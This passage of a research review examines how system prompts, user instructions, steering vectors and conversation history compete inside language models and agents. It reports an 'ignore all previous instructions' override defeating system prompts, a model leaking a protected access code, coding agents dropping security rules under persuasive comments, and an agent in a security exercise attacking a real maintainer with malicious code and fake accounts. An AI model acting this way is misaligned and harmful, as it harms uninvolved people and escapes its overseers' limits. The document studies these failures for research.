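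Results with other directions make that explanation doubtful. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, derived a direction from a model's internal states for the same sentences in two languages. For Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-12B, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen 3.5-9B, at least one combination of layer and strength gave complete control between English and Chinese, both ways. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) describes a similar test with 32 languages in Llama-3.1-8B, scored on whether the answer was relevant and in the right language. Adding the difference between the average states for two languages scored an average of 84.5 out of 100, compared with 67.7 for a written instruction in English. The written instruction did better for six languages, including Swahili, Maltese and Georgian. Many of the failures that Liu and colleagues found may therefore come from their choice of direction. Neither of the other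 studies tested Gemma-3-4B, so its results remain unexplained.

It is unclear whether these vectors reroute computation or just raise the scores of Chinese words at the end of the network. If they only raised scores, a vector made from output weights should work well near the output. In Qwen3-4B, however, the vector worked between layers 9 and 22 and had no effect from layer 24 onwards, which suggests that the middle layers process it. But its strength was the same at every layer, while internal states usually grow with depth, so it was relatively weaker in the later layers. Comparing response maps with and without the vector would help settle the question.

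Srivastav also measured what steering costs, using 200 multiple-choice science questions and Qwen 3.5-2B:

| Condition | Reasons in Chinese | Gives a valid answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Written instruction | 70.5% | 99.0% | 85.5% |
| Moderate steering | 98.0% | 87.0% | 80.5% |
| Strong steering | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Moderate steering controlled the language more reliably than the instruction did, but the model more often failed to give its answer in the required form. Strong steering changed the language every time, but the model could no longer do the task.

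### What a written instruction does differently

Steering usually adds the same vector at every token it touches. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared this with the effect of a prompt by recording a model's states for the same response with and without an instruction, for example an instruction to flatter the user. The instruction moved the state a long way at some tokens and hardly at all at others. They could imitate this better with a vector whose strength depends on the state x at each token:

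new state = x + α max(0, w · x + b) z

z is the direction of the shift, α sets its overall strength, and w and b determine which tokens receive it. This method worked better than existing steering methods on three benchmarks.

Where the expression inside the max function is positive, a small change δ in the original state changes the new state by δ + α(w · δ)z. The response to the content therefore changes at the same layer as the shift, whereas a constant vector can change it only in later layers, so the formula does not describe a relocation. Heyman and Vandeputte acknowledge that not every instruction acts along a single direction, so the formula is too simple for some prompts.

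Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that adding a steering vector almost surely produces a state that no prompt could produce exactly. Prompts consist of separate tokens, so they can reach only a countable set of states in a continuous space. The proof does not rule out a prompt that comes close enough for the difference not to matter. Mishra and colleagues searched for prompts that would reproduce steered states in three models and found no close match, but such a search can cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts.

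An artificial edit is therefore better evidence about instructions if its further effects match those of the written instruction. Mohapatra and Bassett tested their edit by comparing the pattern of influence among their chosen components after the edit with the pattern under a written question about Fact 2. The edit reduced the squared distance between the two patterns by 93 per cent in Gemma and 77 per cent in Qwen.

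A written instruction can also move the state without much effect on behaviour. *Causeway* (2026) describes this in robot controllers that take instructions in words. When researchers replaced the instruction while a robot was working, the internal representation of the text always changed, but the effect on the robot's movements was weaker the closer the robot was to its original target. When the new instruction came after the robot had finished its first task, the robot carried it out in only 3 to 50 per cent of attempts, depending on the first task. Editing the part of the state that produces the movements made the robot respond to the new instruction again.

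## Tests of which instruction governs the answer

Most of the transformer experiments so far used one instruction at a time. In practice, a system prompt may specify English while the user asks for French, and only one can govern the answer. If an instruction only relocates the internal state, a competing instruction should offset it gradually, because the two displacements add up. If an instruction changes the response map, the information it makes irrelevant should lose its effect on the answer.

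Neither prediction is strict, because displacement can produce a sudden change in one answer and a gradual change across many. Suppose a system prompt gives its answer a lead of 3 over the user's preferred answer, and the user's instruction reduces this lead by its own strength, u. The lead shrinks steadily as u grows, but the answer changes only when u passes 3. If the initial lead varies from prompt to prompt, the share of answers that follow the system prompt falls gradually as u grows.

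Rerouting can also be partial, as in the Stroop model, where some information about the ignored word always gets through. A competing instruction may still override an instruction that blocks irrelevant material, as the two-channel network showed, so resistance to irrelevant material and resistance to competing instructions need separate tests.

### More refusals or better ones

Safety prompts are a convenient first test because developers add them to make a model respond to a particular feature of a request, whether it is unsafe. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts and recorded which requests each model refused. Ten of the models received 850 requests, 600 of them unsafe. The 72 system prompts belonged to eight families, each with its own priority, such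 as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking about unclear intentions. Some were as vague as "Be safety-first when responding", while others gave explicit rules and said what to do in uncertain cases.

A prompt that makes a model refuse more unsafe requests may have made it better at telling them from safe ones, or just more willing to refuse. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and FA the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on a normal distribution, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

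discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

response criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

A higher d′ means the model better distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones in what it refuses. A lower c means the model refuses more readily.

| Model's behaviour | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| More willing to refuse | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |
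| Better at telling requests apart | 93% | 7% | 3 | 0 |

Greater willingness to refuse and better discrimination between safe and unsafe requests each raise refusals of unsafe requests to 93 per cent. Greater willingness also almost doubles refusals of safe requests, while better discrimination more than halves them.

The system prompts mostly changed the criterion (c). Gupta and Tanwisuth report that prompt family had a partial η² of 0.286 for the criterion and 0.080 for discriminability (d′). Partial η² is the share of variation that a factor explains once the other factors' contributions are set aside. All 13 models were more willing to refuse under the prompts about refusing (average c = 0.302) than under the prompts about answering (0.553). At these averages, a model with a d′ of 2.4 would refuse 82 per cent of unsafe and 7 per cent of safe requests under the prompts about refusing,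 and 74 and 4 per cent under the prompts about answering. More explicit prompts also lowered the criterion, from 0.506 to 0.363, without reliably changing d′. Both measures depended far more on the model than on the prompt.

The evidence on the most capable models is limited. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received only 28 to 30 requests. When Gupta and Tanwisuth restricted all 13 models to the same 28 requests, prompt family still explained more of the criterion (0.215) than of discriminability (0.060). But only eight of those requests were unsafe, so the data provide little basis for comparing the three models with one another. Classification errors add to the uncertainty. A small language model classified the answers, and a human rater agreed with the final label on 72 of 105 answers from these three models. Gupta and Tanwisuth also counted a clarifying question as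 a failure to refuse, which may help explain why prompts that encouraged such questions produced a slightly lower d′.

A shift in the criterion does not identify the internal mechanism, even though it looks like relocation. Suppose a model refuses any request with a refusal score above 1. Scores average 0 for safe requests and 2 for unsafe ones, with a standard deviation of 1, which gives the first row of the table. A prompt that adds 0.5 to every score produces the second row. A prompt that doubles every score also produces the second row, because it moves the averages to 0 and 4 and the standard deviation to 2. The refusal rates are identical, although only the second prompt changes how strongly the score depends on the request.

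Discriminability also measures only one distinction, which these models already learned to make in training. A prompt could change which other features of a request matter without changing d′.

### System prompts against users

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested direct conflicts between instructions that a computer program can score. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible constraints, such as answering in JSON (a data format) or in plain English, and put one in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then swapped them. When each kind of instruction was given on its own, average compliance was above 0.94 in all eight models. In conflicts, compliance with the system prompt ranged from 0.10 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.96 in the most compliant model. Inability to follow the instructions can't explain such a difference.

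The effect of wording varied by model. When the user's message began with an order to ignore all previous instructions, the two Llama models followed the system prompt in at most 2 per cent of cases, while Gemma-4-31B still followed it in most cases. Wording that stressed the system prompt's authority raised compliance by 27 percentage points in gpt-oss-20b but had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B.

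To isolate the effect of the system prompt, Balp-Straffon and colleagues also put both constraints in one user message and measured how often the model followed the first. They subtracted that rate from the rate at which it followed the same constraint in the system prompt. The difference was +0.45 for Gemma-4-31B and +0.20 for gpt-oss-20b, but −0.29 and −0.26 for the Llama models, a result they describe as "anti-hierarchy".

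### Position, role and label

That comparison changes the role of the system prompt and also moves two instructions from one message into two. A system prompt usually has a position (it comes first), a role (the chat format marks it as a system message) and perhaps a label (words such as "Operator policy"). In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) varied each of these separately while keeping the text of the instructions fixed. They used 1,080 scenarios and collected 1.89 million replies from 14 open models. They ran the Qwen models with and without a reasoning stage, which made 26 combinations of model and setting.

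Among replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, 72 to 95 per cent followed the first when both were in the same message, and 23 to 63 per cent did when they were in separate messages. Splitting the message lowered the first instruction's share by at least 20 percentage points in every combination.

The "anti-hierarchy" result may therefore have a simpler explanation. If the Llama models also favour the first line within a message but not across messages, putting the instructions in separate messages could lower compliance by 29 points even if the system role had no effect. This is a conjecture, because Laddha and colleagues tested no Llama models. By the same reasoning, the positive differences for Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-20b may understate how much the system role helps.

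How much the role itself mattered depended on the model. When a policy came first in the system message and a conflicting line came later, Qwen 3 models followed the policy in 6 to 17 per cent of conflicts, Qwen 3.5 models in 12 to 42 per cent, and the two gpt-oss models in 63 and 76 per cent. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to rank system and developer messages above user messages, but they also differ from the Qwen models in other ways. When the policy came at the end, the gpt-oss models followed it in about 88 per cent of conflicts if it was a real developer message, but in 54 to 63 per cent if it was the same labelled text in a user message.

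In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, however, a policy at the start won less often as a real system message than as labelled user text, in all 26 combinations and by 6 to 49 points. This is weak evidence that the system role harms compliance, because the chat formats also put the tool descriptions in the system message, so changing the role also changed the text next to the policy. The drop did not appear in formatting tasks, which had no such tools.

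A constraint's stated source can also affect whether a model follows it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which a user message attributed one constraint to a chief executive and the other to an intern, or used similar contrasts in expertise or popularity. Three models followed the more authoritative source in 31 to 61 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 18 per cent for real system prompts. Part of this gap may again come from putting both constraints in one message.

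### Decoding the winner

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then recorded the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B, the model that followed the system prompt least, at the last token of the prompt. They trained linear decoders on these recordings to predict whether the model would follow the system prompt or the user. The best decoder had a balanced accuracy of 0.97, a measure that gives both outcomes equal weight. A classifier reached 0.80 using only the pair of constraints, the styles of wording and which way round the constraints were.

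The difference between 0.97 and 0.80 may overstate how much the internal state adds. The simpler classifier adds up a separate weight for each fact, so it cannot represent a preference for plain English over JSON, which makes the system prompt win in one arrangement and lose in the other. An ordinary table of results for each pair and arrangement would show this preference.

Decoding which instruction wins is also different from decoding an ignored instruction. Researchers train the decoder on outcomes, so when the user wins, its correct output is that the user wins. The decoder could get this right even if the state at the last token contained nothing about the system prompt's request for JSON. Balp-Straffon and colleagues suggest that the model's arbitration can be readable even when the output goes against it, but a decoder trained on outcomes can't show this because its correct answer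 always matches the output. To show that an ignored instruction is still present, researchers have to label each case by what the instruction asked for and test the decoder on cases where the model did something else.

The group also used decoders to steer the model. They trained one decoder on each of four pairs of constraints, averaged the four decoders' directions and added a multiple of the average to the state at layer 12. Among answers that were not broken or repetitive, compliance with the system prompt rose from 0.132 to 0.395 at strength 5 and 0.530 at strength 7. The individual directions reached 0.11 to 0.26 when used alone at strength 5.

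For two of the pairs, steering worked in only one arrangement. For example, the steered model obeyed a system prompt that asked for plain English when the user wanted JSON, but it still did not obey one that asked for JSON when the user wanted plain English. A direction that favoured plain English, whoever asked for it, would have the same effect. For the other two pairs, which concerned lists and greetings, steering helped in both arrangements, which is better evidence that it favoured the system prompt.

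The direction that best separated the outcomes on these four pairs was a poor one for steering and raised compliance only to 0.156. A decoder of this type divides the average difference between outcomes by how much the state normally varies, so it can give most weight to a small but reliable difference that later layers ignore. Suppose the state has two coordinates:

| Coordinate | Average difference between outcomes | Variance | Decoder's weight |
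|---|---|---|---|
| Drives the answer | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Has no effect on the answer | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 |

Adding a vector of length 7 along the decoder's direction moves the coordinate that drives the answer by less than 0.2. Langdon and Engel found a similar mismatch in their recurrent network, where pushing along a decoder's axis for motion hardly changed the network's choices.

Compliance rose gradually with steering strength, as expected if displacements compete. But the curve averages hundreds of answers, each of which may have changed suddenly. A constant vector at layer 12 could also have rerouted the computation in later layers, and nobody has compared those layers' response maps with and without the vector.

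Steering with a direction derived from conflicts does not always make a model favor the system prompt. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, found that in the same model, the decoder directions for system-versus-user conflicts differed from those for conflicts between social authorities. Zeng then subtracted the average state for system-versus-user conflicts from the average state for conflicts between a majority and a minority opinion, and steered the model with the difference. When the system prompt and the user set conflicting word limits for a simple question, steering shortened the answers regardless of which had asked for brevity. Zeng interprets this as stronger instruction-following regardless of role, but a vector that only shortened answers would produce the same result.

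### Strengthening an ignored instruction

Amplifying what the model already takes from an ignored instruction is a better way to test whether that instruction is still available. Zeng, Lee and colleagues first found the attention heads in which the user's instruction contributed more to the next word than the system prompt did. In those heads, they multiplied the content copied from the system prompt by a number above 1 and the content copied from the user's instruction by a number below 1.

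Suppose a head gives one fifth of its attention to the system prompt, whose content raises the score for English by 5, and four fifths to the user's message, whose content lowers it by 5. The net effect is

0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 5 = −3

Doubling the system prompt's content and dividing the user's by four changes this to

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1.25 = +1

This method raised compliance with the system prompt from 4–18 per cent to 70–92 per cent in three models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Adding a sentence to the system prompt to insist on the constraint gave at most 32 per cent compliance. The edit only rescales existing content, so the tokens of the ignored instruction must still have carried usable information about the behaviour it specified. The amount the edit adds depends on the text, so it is not a fixed displacement. Someone must mark the two instructions in advance, and the method can strengthen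 either one. In the tests with chief executives and interns, Zeng, Lee and colleagues used it to suppress the more authoritative source.

The clearest evidence of competing displacements comes from robots. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, studied models that predict future video together with a robot's actions. These models often reach for the object that their training favours, even when the instruction names another. Ji and colleagues propose that the internal state at each object in the image is a sum. Let v be the object's appearance, P a displacement attached to the object that training favours, and I a displacement attached to the object that the instruction names. If training favours object B, the states are:

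| Instruction | State at object A | State at object B |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up A | v(A) + I | v(B) + P |
| Pick up B | v(A) | v(B) + P + I |

Under the instruction to pick up A, I and P support different objects, and on this account the stronger one determines the action. The researchers estimated I by comparing the same scene under both instructions. Subtracting the state at B from the state at A gives v(A) − v(B) − P + I in the first row and v(A) − v(B) − P − I in the second, so half the difference between them is I.

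With I amplified, the success rate rose from 3.8 to 53.0 per cent without further training. In a separate test, shifting the component associated with P towards the named object raised the success rate to 50.8 per cent. Both results fit the idea that displacements compete. But the edits depend on knowing where the objects are in the image, so they may supply some of the information the model should have worked out. The researchers also could not separate P from the difference in the objects' appearance. Even if the displacements add together at the objects, they may change how later layers respond.

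This work also tested whether the ignored instruction could be decoded, by training decoders to identify the object the instruction named rather than the one the robot chose. Their accuracy averaged 51.5 per cent across layers and components in a model that ignored instructions, where chance is 50 per cent, and 77.5 per cent in a version trained to follow them. Additional training that rewarded the model for making the named object linearly decodable raised success from 5.1 to 65.1 per cent. It made I larger while largely preserving its direction, so an instruction can be hard for a linear decoder to read and still affect behaviour once amplified. The gain from this training doesn't contradict the poor steering results in Llama, where the researchers fitted decoders to a finished model, and those decoders could pick up differences that its later layers never used.

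### Where an override begins

A wrong answer alone does not show how the competing instruction won. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, used the written reasoning of three models to divide failures into stages:

- In an identification failure, the reasoning omits or misstates an instruction that should govern the answer.
- In a resolution failure, it mentions the relevant instructions but misses the conflict between them or ranks them wrongly.
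- In a realisation failure, it reaches the right decision but the final answer violates it.

The most common failure depended on the model and the task. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly failed to resolve conflicting formatting rules when they were close together. When other turns separated the rules, it increasingly failed to identify the system prompt's rule, which is one way models lose instructions over time. In safety conflicts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed at realisation.

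In one realisation failure, the system prompt contained an access code that the model was not to reveal. The user asked for the system prompt as pseudocode. The model wrote in its reasoning that the code must not appear in the answer, but included it in the pseudocode.

Kariyappa and Suh also found that Gemma-4-31B could almost always detect a conflict when asked, even under conditions where it never followed the system prompt. This resembles goal neglect in people, who can sometimes state a rule they fail to apply. But the question about conflicts is a new instruction, so a correct reply does not show that the model detected the conflict while answering the user. Models seldom mention conflicts unprompted. Laddha and colleagues searched for phrases indicating a conflict and found them in at most 2.92 per cent of replies that followed one of two competing lines.

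Detection can still help if something acts on it. When models reviewed their own drafts for violations and rewrote them, failures to follow formatting rules fell by 81 to 99 per cent. Attacks that adapted to the model's answers were harder to stop. Checking only the input cut their success by 56 per cent for Gemma-4-31B and 45 per cent for GPT-5.3, while reviewing drafts cut it by 49 and 30 per cent. Both methods helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 less. The input check detected almost all the attacks that still succeeded, so many of those failures must have occurred after detection.

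The written reasoning is only indirect evidence about these stages, because a model may use an instruction it doesn't mention or mention one that doesn't affect its answer. Another model, which was given the known conflict and the reasoning, also classified the failures.

Attention heads may also divide into those that detect a conflict and those that resolve it. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) finds that when models receive contradictory examples of a task, disabling certain heads makes later ones less susceptible to the misleading examples. This complicates activation patching, because researchers could mistake a head that encodes the conflict for one that resolves it. Replacing that head's output with its output from consistent examples may improve the answer by removing the conflict.

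*Diagnose, Localize, Align* (2025) compares attention on matched prompts whose instructions either conflict or agree, to find the heads that determine which instruction the model follows. A head whose attention changes is a reasonable place to start, but it could be responding to the conflict without affecting which instruction the model follows.

Training can make overrides less common. For *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) wrote 9,544 examples with two instructions, each to process the message that contains the other. In one example, the system prompt's instruction is to put tags around the user's message, and the user's instruction is to swap upper and lower case in the system prompt. The correct answer is the user's message, unchanged, between tags, so the user's words still affect the answer, but as text to process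 and not as a command.

Chen and colleagues measured performance under conflict as a percentage of performance without it. After this training, this percentage rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma 4 12B, averaged over benchmarks with other kinds of conflict. Rerouting would produce this behaviour, since the same words lose one kind of influence and keep another. But the group measured only behaviour, and a stronger displacement in favour of the system prompt could also explain some of the improvement, especially where the competing answers are simple alternatives such as two languages.

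### Rerouting and override on the same prompts

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to measuring both a changed response and an override. The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B factual questions together with a false claim, such as that the capital of France is New York. One instruction told the model to trust its own knowledge if the two conflicted, and another told it to treat the user's input as authoritative. The researchers selected cases in which the model gave the true answer. They then took two internal states from the same response in which both answers were strongly present, and added a small amount of them to the model's internal states during reasoning.

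This edit changed the final answer in 10.3 per cent of cases when the instruction favoured the user, but only 1.4 per cent when it favoured the model's own knowledge. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues argue that steering alone cannot explain the difference, because the edit was the same under both instructions. They conclude that the model uses a signal of internal conflict to determine when to follow the instruction.

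The instruction may instead have changed only how close the model was to switching. Suppose the true answer leads by 1 under one instruction and by 4 under the other, and the edit reduces both leads by 2. The edit then reverses the first answer but not the second, even though it had the same effect on both leads. Before the edit, the model adopted the false claim in 39 per cent of low-conflict cases and 53 per cent of high-conflict ones when instructed to trust the user, compared with 11 and 7 per cent under the opposite instruction. The true answers it still gave under the first instruction therefore probably had smaller leads. Reporting how much the edit changed the lead, as the group did in another experiment, would help to show which explanation is right.

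Mohapatra and Bassett measured response maps more directly, and their added displacement overrode the written question on every prompt where the two questions had different answers. That left no failures to compare with the successes. Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced the heads that different instructions use, but not when instructions conflict. The conflict studies record many successes and failures but don't measure response maps. None of these studies shows whether a larger change in the response map makes an instruction harder to override.

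An experiment could use the stories introduced earlier, with a system prompt that asks for the topic and a user who asks for the emotion in increasingly forceful wordings. For each prompt, researchers would slightly change the story's emotion, measure the effect on later attention heads, and record the lead of the topic answer over the emotion answer. If rerouting protects an instruction, then among prompts with the same lead, the model should keep following the system prompt against more forceful user requests when the story's emotion has less effect on those heads. If only the lead matters, the measured effects should not help predict when the model switches to the user's request.

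## Whether instructions hold over long conversations and in working agents

The conflict tests mostly placed the competing instructions close to the answer. In a long conversation, thousands of tokens may separate the system prompt from the reply. The gap can be even larger for an agent, a model that carries out a task by calling tools and reading the results. An instruction could lose its influence because its effect fades as text accumulates, or because the new text contains something that competes with it, such as a series of earlier replies that broke the instruction. Fading should depend on the amount of text, and competition on its content.

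### Dilution by length

If an attention head gives every token the same score, the 100 tokens of an instruction hold 10 per cent of its attention among 1,000 tokens and 1 per cent among 10,000. But training can lead a head to give the instruction higher scores. If each instruction token scores s more than each of the T other tokens, then

instruction's share = 100eˢ / (100eˢ + T)

| Score advantage, s | 1,000 tokens in all | 10,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
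|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2.4 | 55% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 4.6 | 92% | 50% | 1% |

A fixed advantage delays the dilution but can't prevent it. The instruction's share of attention falls gradually, but its effect on later layers can end suddenly. In an earlier example, an instruction switched off a feed-forward unit as long as it held more than a third of the attention. With an advantage of 4.6, its share would stay above a third until the text reached 19,900 tokens. Beyond that length, the unit would respond to the rest of the text again, and the rerouting would be lost.

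Trained heads need not follow this calculation. A head can give very low scores to irrelevant text, so thousands of extra tokens take little attention from the instruction. Later tokens can also copy information from the instruction and pass it on.

An early explanation for why chatbots stop following their system prompts was dilution, meaning that the prompt gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had pairs of chatbots with instructions talk to each other. Models such as LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds, which the group attributed partly to this decline in attention. But each round also added text from the other chatbot, and competition between that text and the instructions could have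 contributed to the drift.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured fading with the later text held fixed. Pairs of prompts that differed in a word, in phrasing, in language or in topic preceded the same human-written passage. Xiang recorded how far apart the two internal states remained as the model read up to about 2,000 tokens of the passage. The difference shrank approximately as

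difference ∝ t^(−α)

where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. Dilution under equal attention corresponds to α = 1, so ten times as much text leaves a tenth of the difference. Beyond the first layers, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models, which leaves 20 to 28 per cent. In untrained networks of the same design, it was only about 0.2 to 0.5.

Training therefore made the prompt fade faster. According to Xiang, this happens because training suppresses the copying of prompt information from token to token. Attention shares alone would have been misleading, because trained heads often attend heavily to the first token without getting useful information from it. Xiang also proves that, if attention scores stay within fixed limits, the difference must eventually shrink almost as fast as 1/t. For trained models, though, the bound is too loose to predict anything at the lengths measured.

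Most of these prompts were ordinary passages rather than instructions, and a smaller difference in the internal state does not necessarily change the answer. The fixed passage also removes one way an instruction can keep affecting the output. A model told to answer in French normally produces French text, which makes more French likely even if the instruction's own effect has faded.

Xiang also tried raising the attention scores of instruction tokens. This made models follow the instruction more often, but they also tended to repeat its words. In conversations with several turns, a boost that grew with the length of the text worked no better than a constant one of the same average size, so compensating for length did not seem to add any benefit.

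Keeping an instruction in a model's input does not guarantee compliance either. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which the user asks for every reply to begin with the letter r. An ordinary system complied at turn 1 but not at turns 4 or 10. A system designed to keep the instruction in its input complied at turns 1 and 10 but not at turn 4. These results come from only one conversation.

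### What earlier replies add

A model's earlier replies can influence its later ones even when nobody argues against an instruction. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) gave three open models 20-turn conversations built from existing sets of questions, and recorded whether each reply contained a factual error, a refusal or sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear). On average, a behaviour was 31 percentage points more likely after a reply that showed it than after one that did not. On one set of unsafe requests, the models refused 90 per cent of the time after refusing the previous request, but 33 per cent after answering it. For factual errors, the difference was only 12 or 13 points.

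Similarity between neighbouring questions could explain much of this. Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other, and a model might refuse two similar requests even in separate conversations. When they shuffled the questions, the average difference fell to 6 points. They conclude that history has more influence in a coherent conversation, but the difference would also have fallen if the similarity between questions had produced most of the effect.

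A better test compared Llama 3.1 8B's replies to the same question after different earlier replies. The behaviour was 3 to 20 points more likely after a reply that had shown it, depending on the dataset. Earlier replies therefore seem to matter, but their effect is probably smaller than the headline figure.

Simhi and colleagues also compared the average internal state at the start of replies with and without each behaviour. The angle between the two averages was 34 to 67 degrees for refusals and 6 to 14 degrees for factual errors. Behaviours with larger angles tended to persist more (rank correlation 0.78). When a model switched behaviour, its state turned on average only 77 per cent of the way from one average to the other. They call this a "geometric trap". But shuffling the questions removed most of the persistence and left the angles almost unchanged, so a large angle alone is not enough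 to keep a model in one behaviour.

### Agents with a goal to keep

An agent's goal can be tested over much longer texts. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt told them either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions. News articles and emails then argued for the other goal, without directly ordering the agent to change. The group measured drift by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure:

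drift = share invested as instructed without pressure − share invested as instructed with pressure

A fall from 80 to 60 per cent gives a score of 0.2. Over 30 trading quarters, four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was low emissions. Telling the agent that this was its only goal significantly reduced the drift.

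In another test, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to minimising emissions. The agent drifted more when the temporary phase was longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned almost completely to its original goal after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens.

This increase could come from the distance to the system prompt or from the growing record of profit-seeking. To separate these explanations, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single token repeated to the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with random strings, and drift rose as the strings accumulated.

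The comparison favours the rival pattern over distance as an explanation for the drift, but it has limitations. Attention heads may give a repeated token lower scores than ordinary text, so the filler may have diluted the instruction less than a real conversation would. The agent also learned from the random strings to do nothing useful, rather than to pursue profit. Most correlations between drift in this test and drift in the original one were not significant, and Arike and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive.

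Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test with newer models. Apart from GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, the models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. They then gave these models a 30-step history in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and let them continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered. The two that drifted had kept to the goal through 30 steps of their own, so length alone does not explain their drift.

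Some of this drift was a failure to undo earlier choices. After a history that included a temporary goal, models often invested new money correctly but did not sell the shares they had inherited. GPT-5 mini recovered fully in the pressure test when the system prompt explicitly covered existing shares, so its earlier drift may have come from an unclear instruction. The effect depended on the task. When models had to put patients in order in a simulated emergency room, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure.

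Menon and colleagues also let models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions while new messages argued for profit. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without its reasoning stage consistently kept pursuing profit. With reasoning, Claude usually switched to low emissions, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably.

How a model handled a direct conflict between instructions did not reliably predict how it handled its history. When the system prompt and the user gave opposite goals, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than the Gemini models did, yet it was more likely to continue an earlier agent's drift. Resistance to a competing instruction and resistance to a competing pattern in the history therefore need separate tests.

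Preferences from training can be a third influence. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in random order and a rule in the system prompt. In some runs, comments in the code argued against the rule. One rule told the agent to use stored login information for speed instead of checking it again before sensitive operations. When the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini went from no violations at the start to violating the rule in all ten runs by the ninth task. It hardly drifted when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed.

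GPT-5 mini never broke a rule that personal data must stay identifiable when no comments opposed it, but it broke the rule in nearly every case when comments argued for privacy. Some of the comments looked like official orders, including a notice that auditors had objected to the practice. An agent that obeyed such a notice may have taken it for a newer company policy.

The best evidence that instructions fade comes from runs without hostile comments, in which GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly broke a rule that told them to write passwords directly into the code. A language model that checked for deliberate violations found none in these runs, so the agents may have failed to apply the rule without choosing to reject it. However, security training and the agents' own earlier code could have competed with the rule.

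Failures in very long runs are not always related to the amount of text. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, describes a simulated vending-machine business in which runs exceeded 20 million tokens. Every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop, from which it rarely recovered, but the collapses had no clear relation to when the model's context window filled up. The survey also warns about compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary to save space. If the summary omits a rule, the agent loses that instruction altogether, without it first fading or competing with other text.

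### A fact that did not stop an attack

Compaction also made it possible to replay a real incident. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a security exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The attack caused no real-world harm.

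In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started from a summary of the agent's work just before the attack. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet connection was real. They then either let the model resume its task with simulated tools for up to 50 turns or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

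With about four additions, Mythos 5 wrote more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, and it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

The model could therefore use the facts, which implied a limit, to answer a question, but they did not determine what it did while pursuing its task. The explicit prohibition usually did, so the agent was not simply ignoring the summary. The direct question may also have helped by asking the model to consider harm, which the task did not do. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would cause harm. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, may have recognised that the researchers were testing its alignment.

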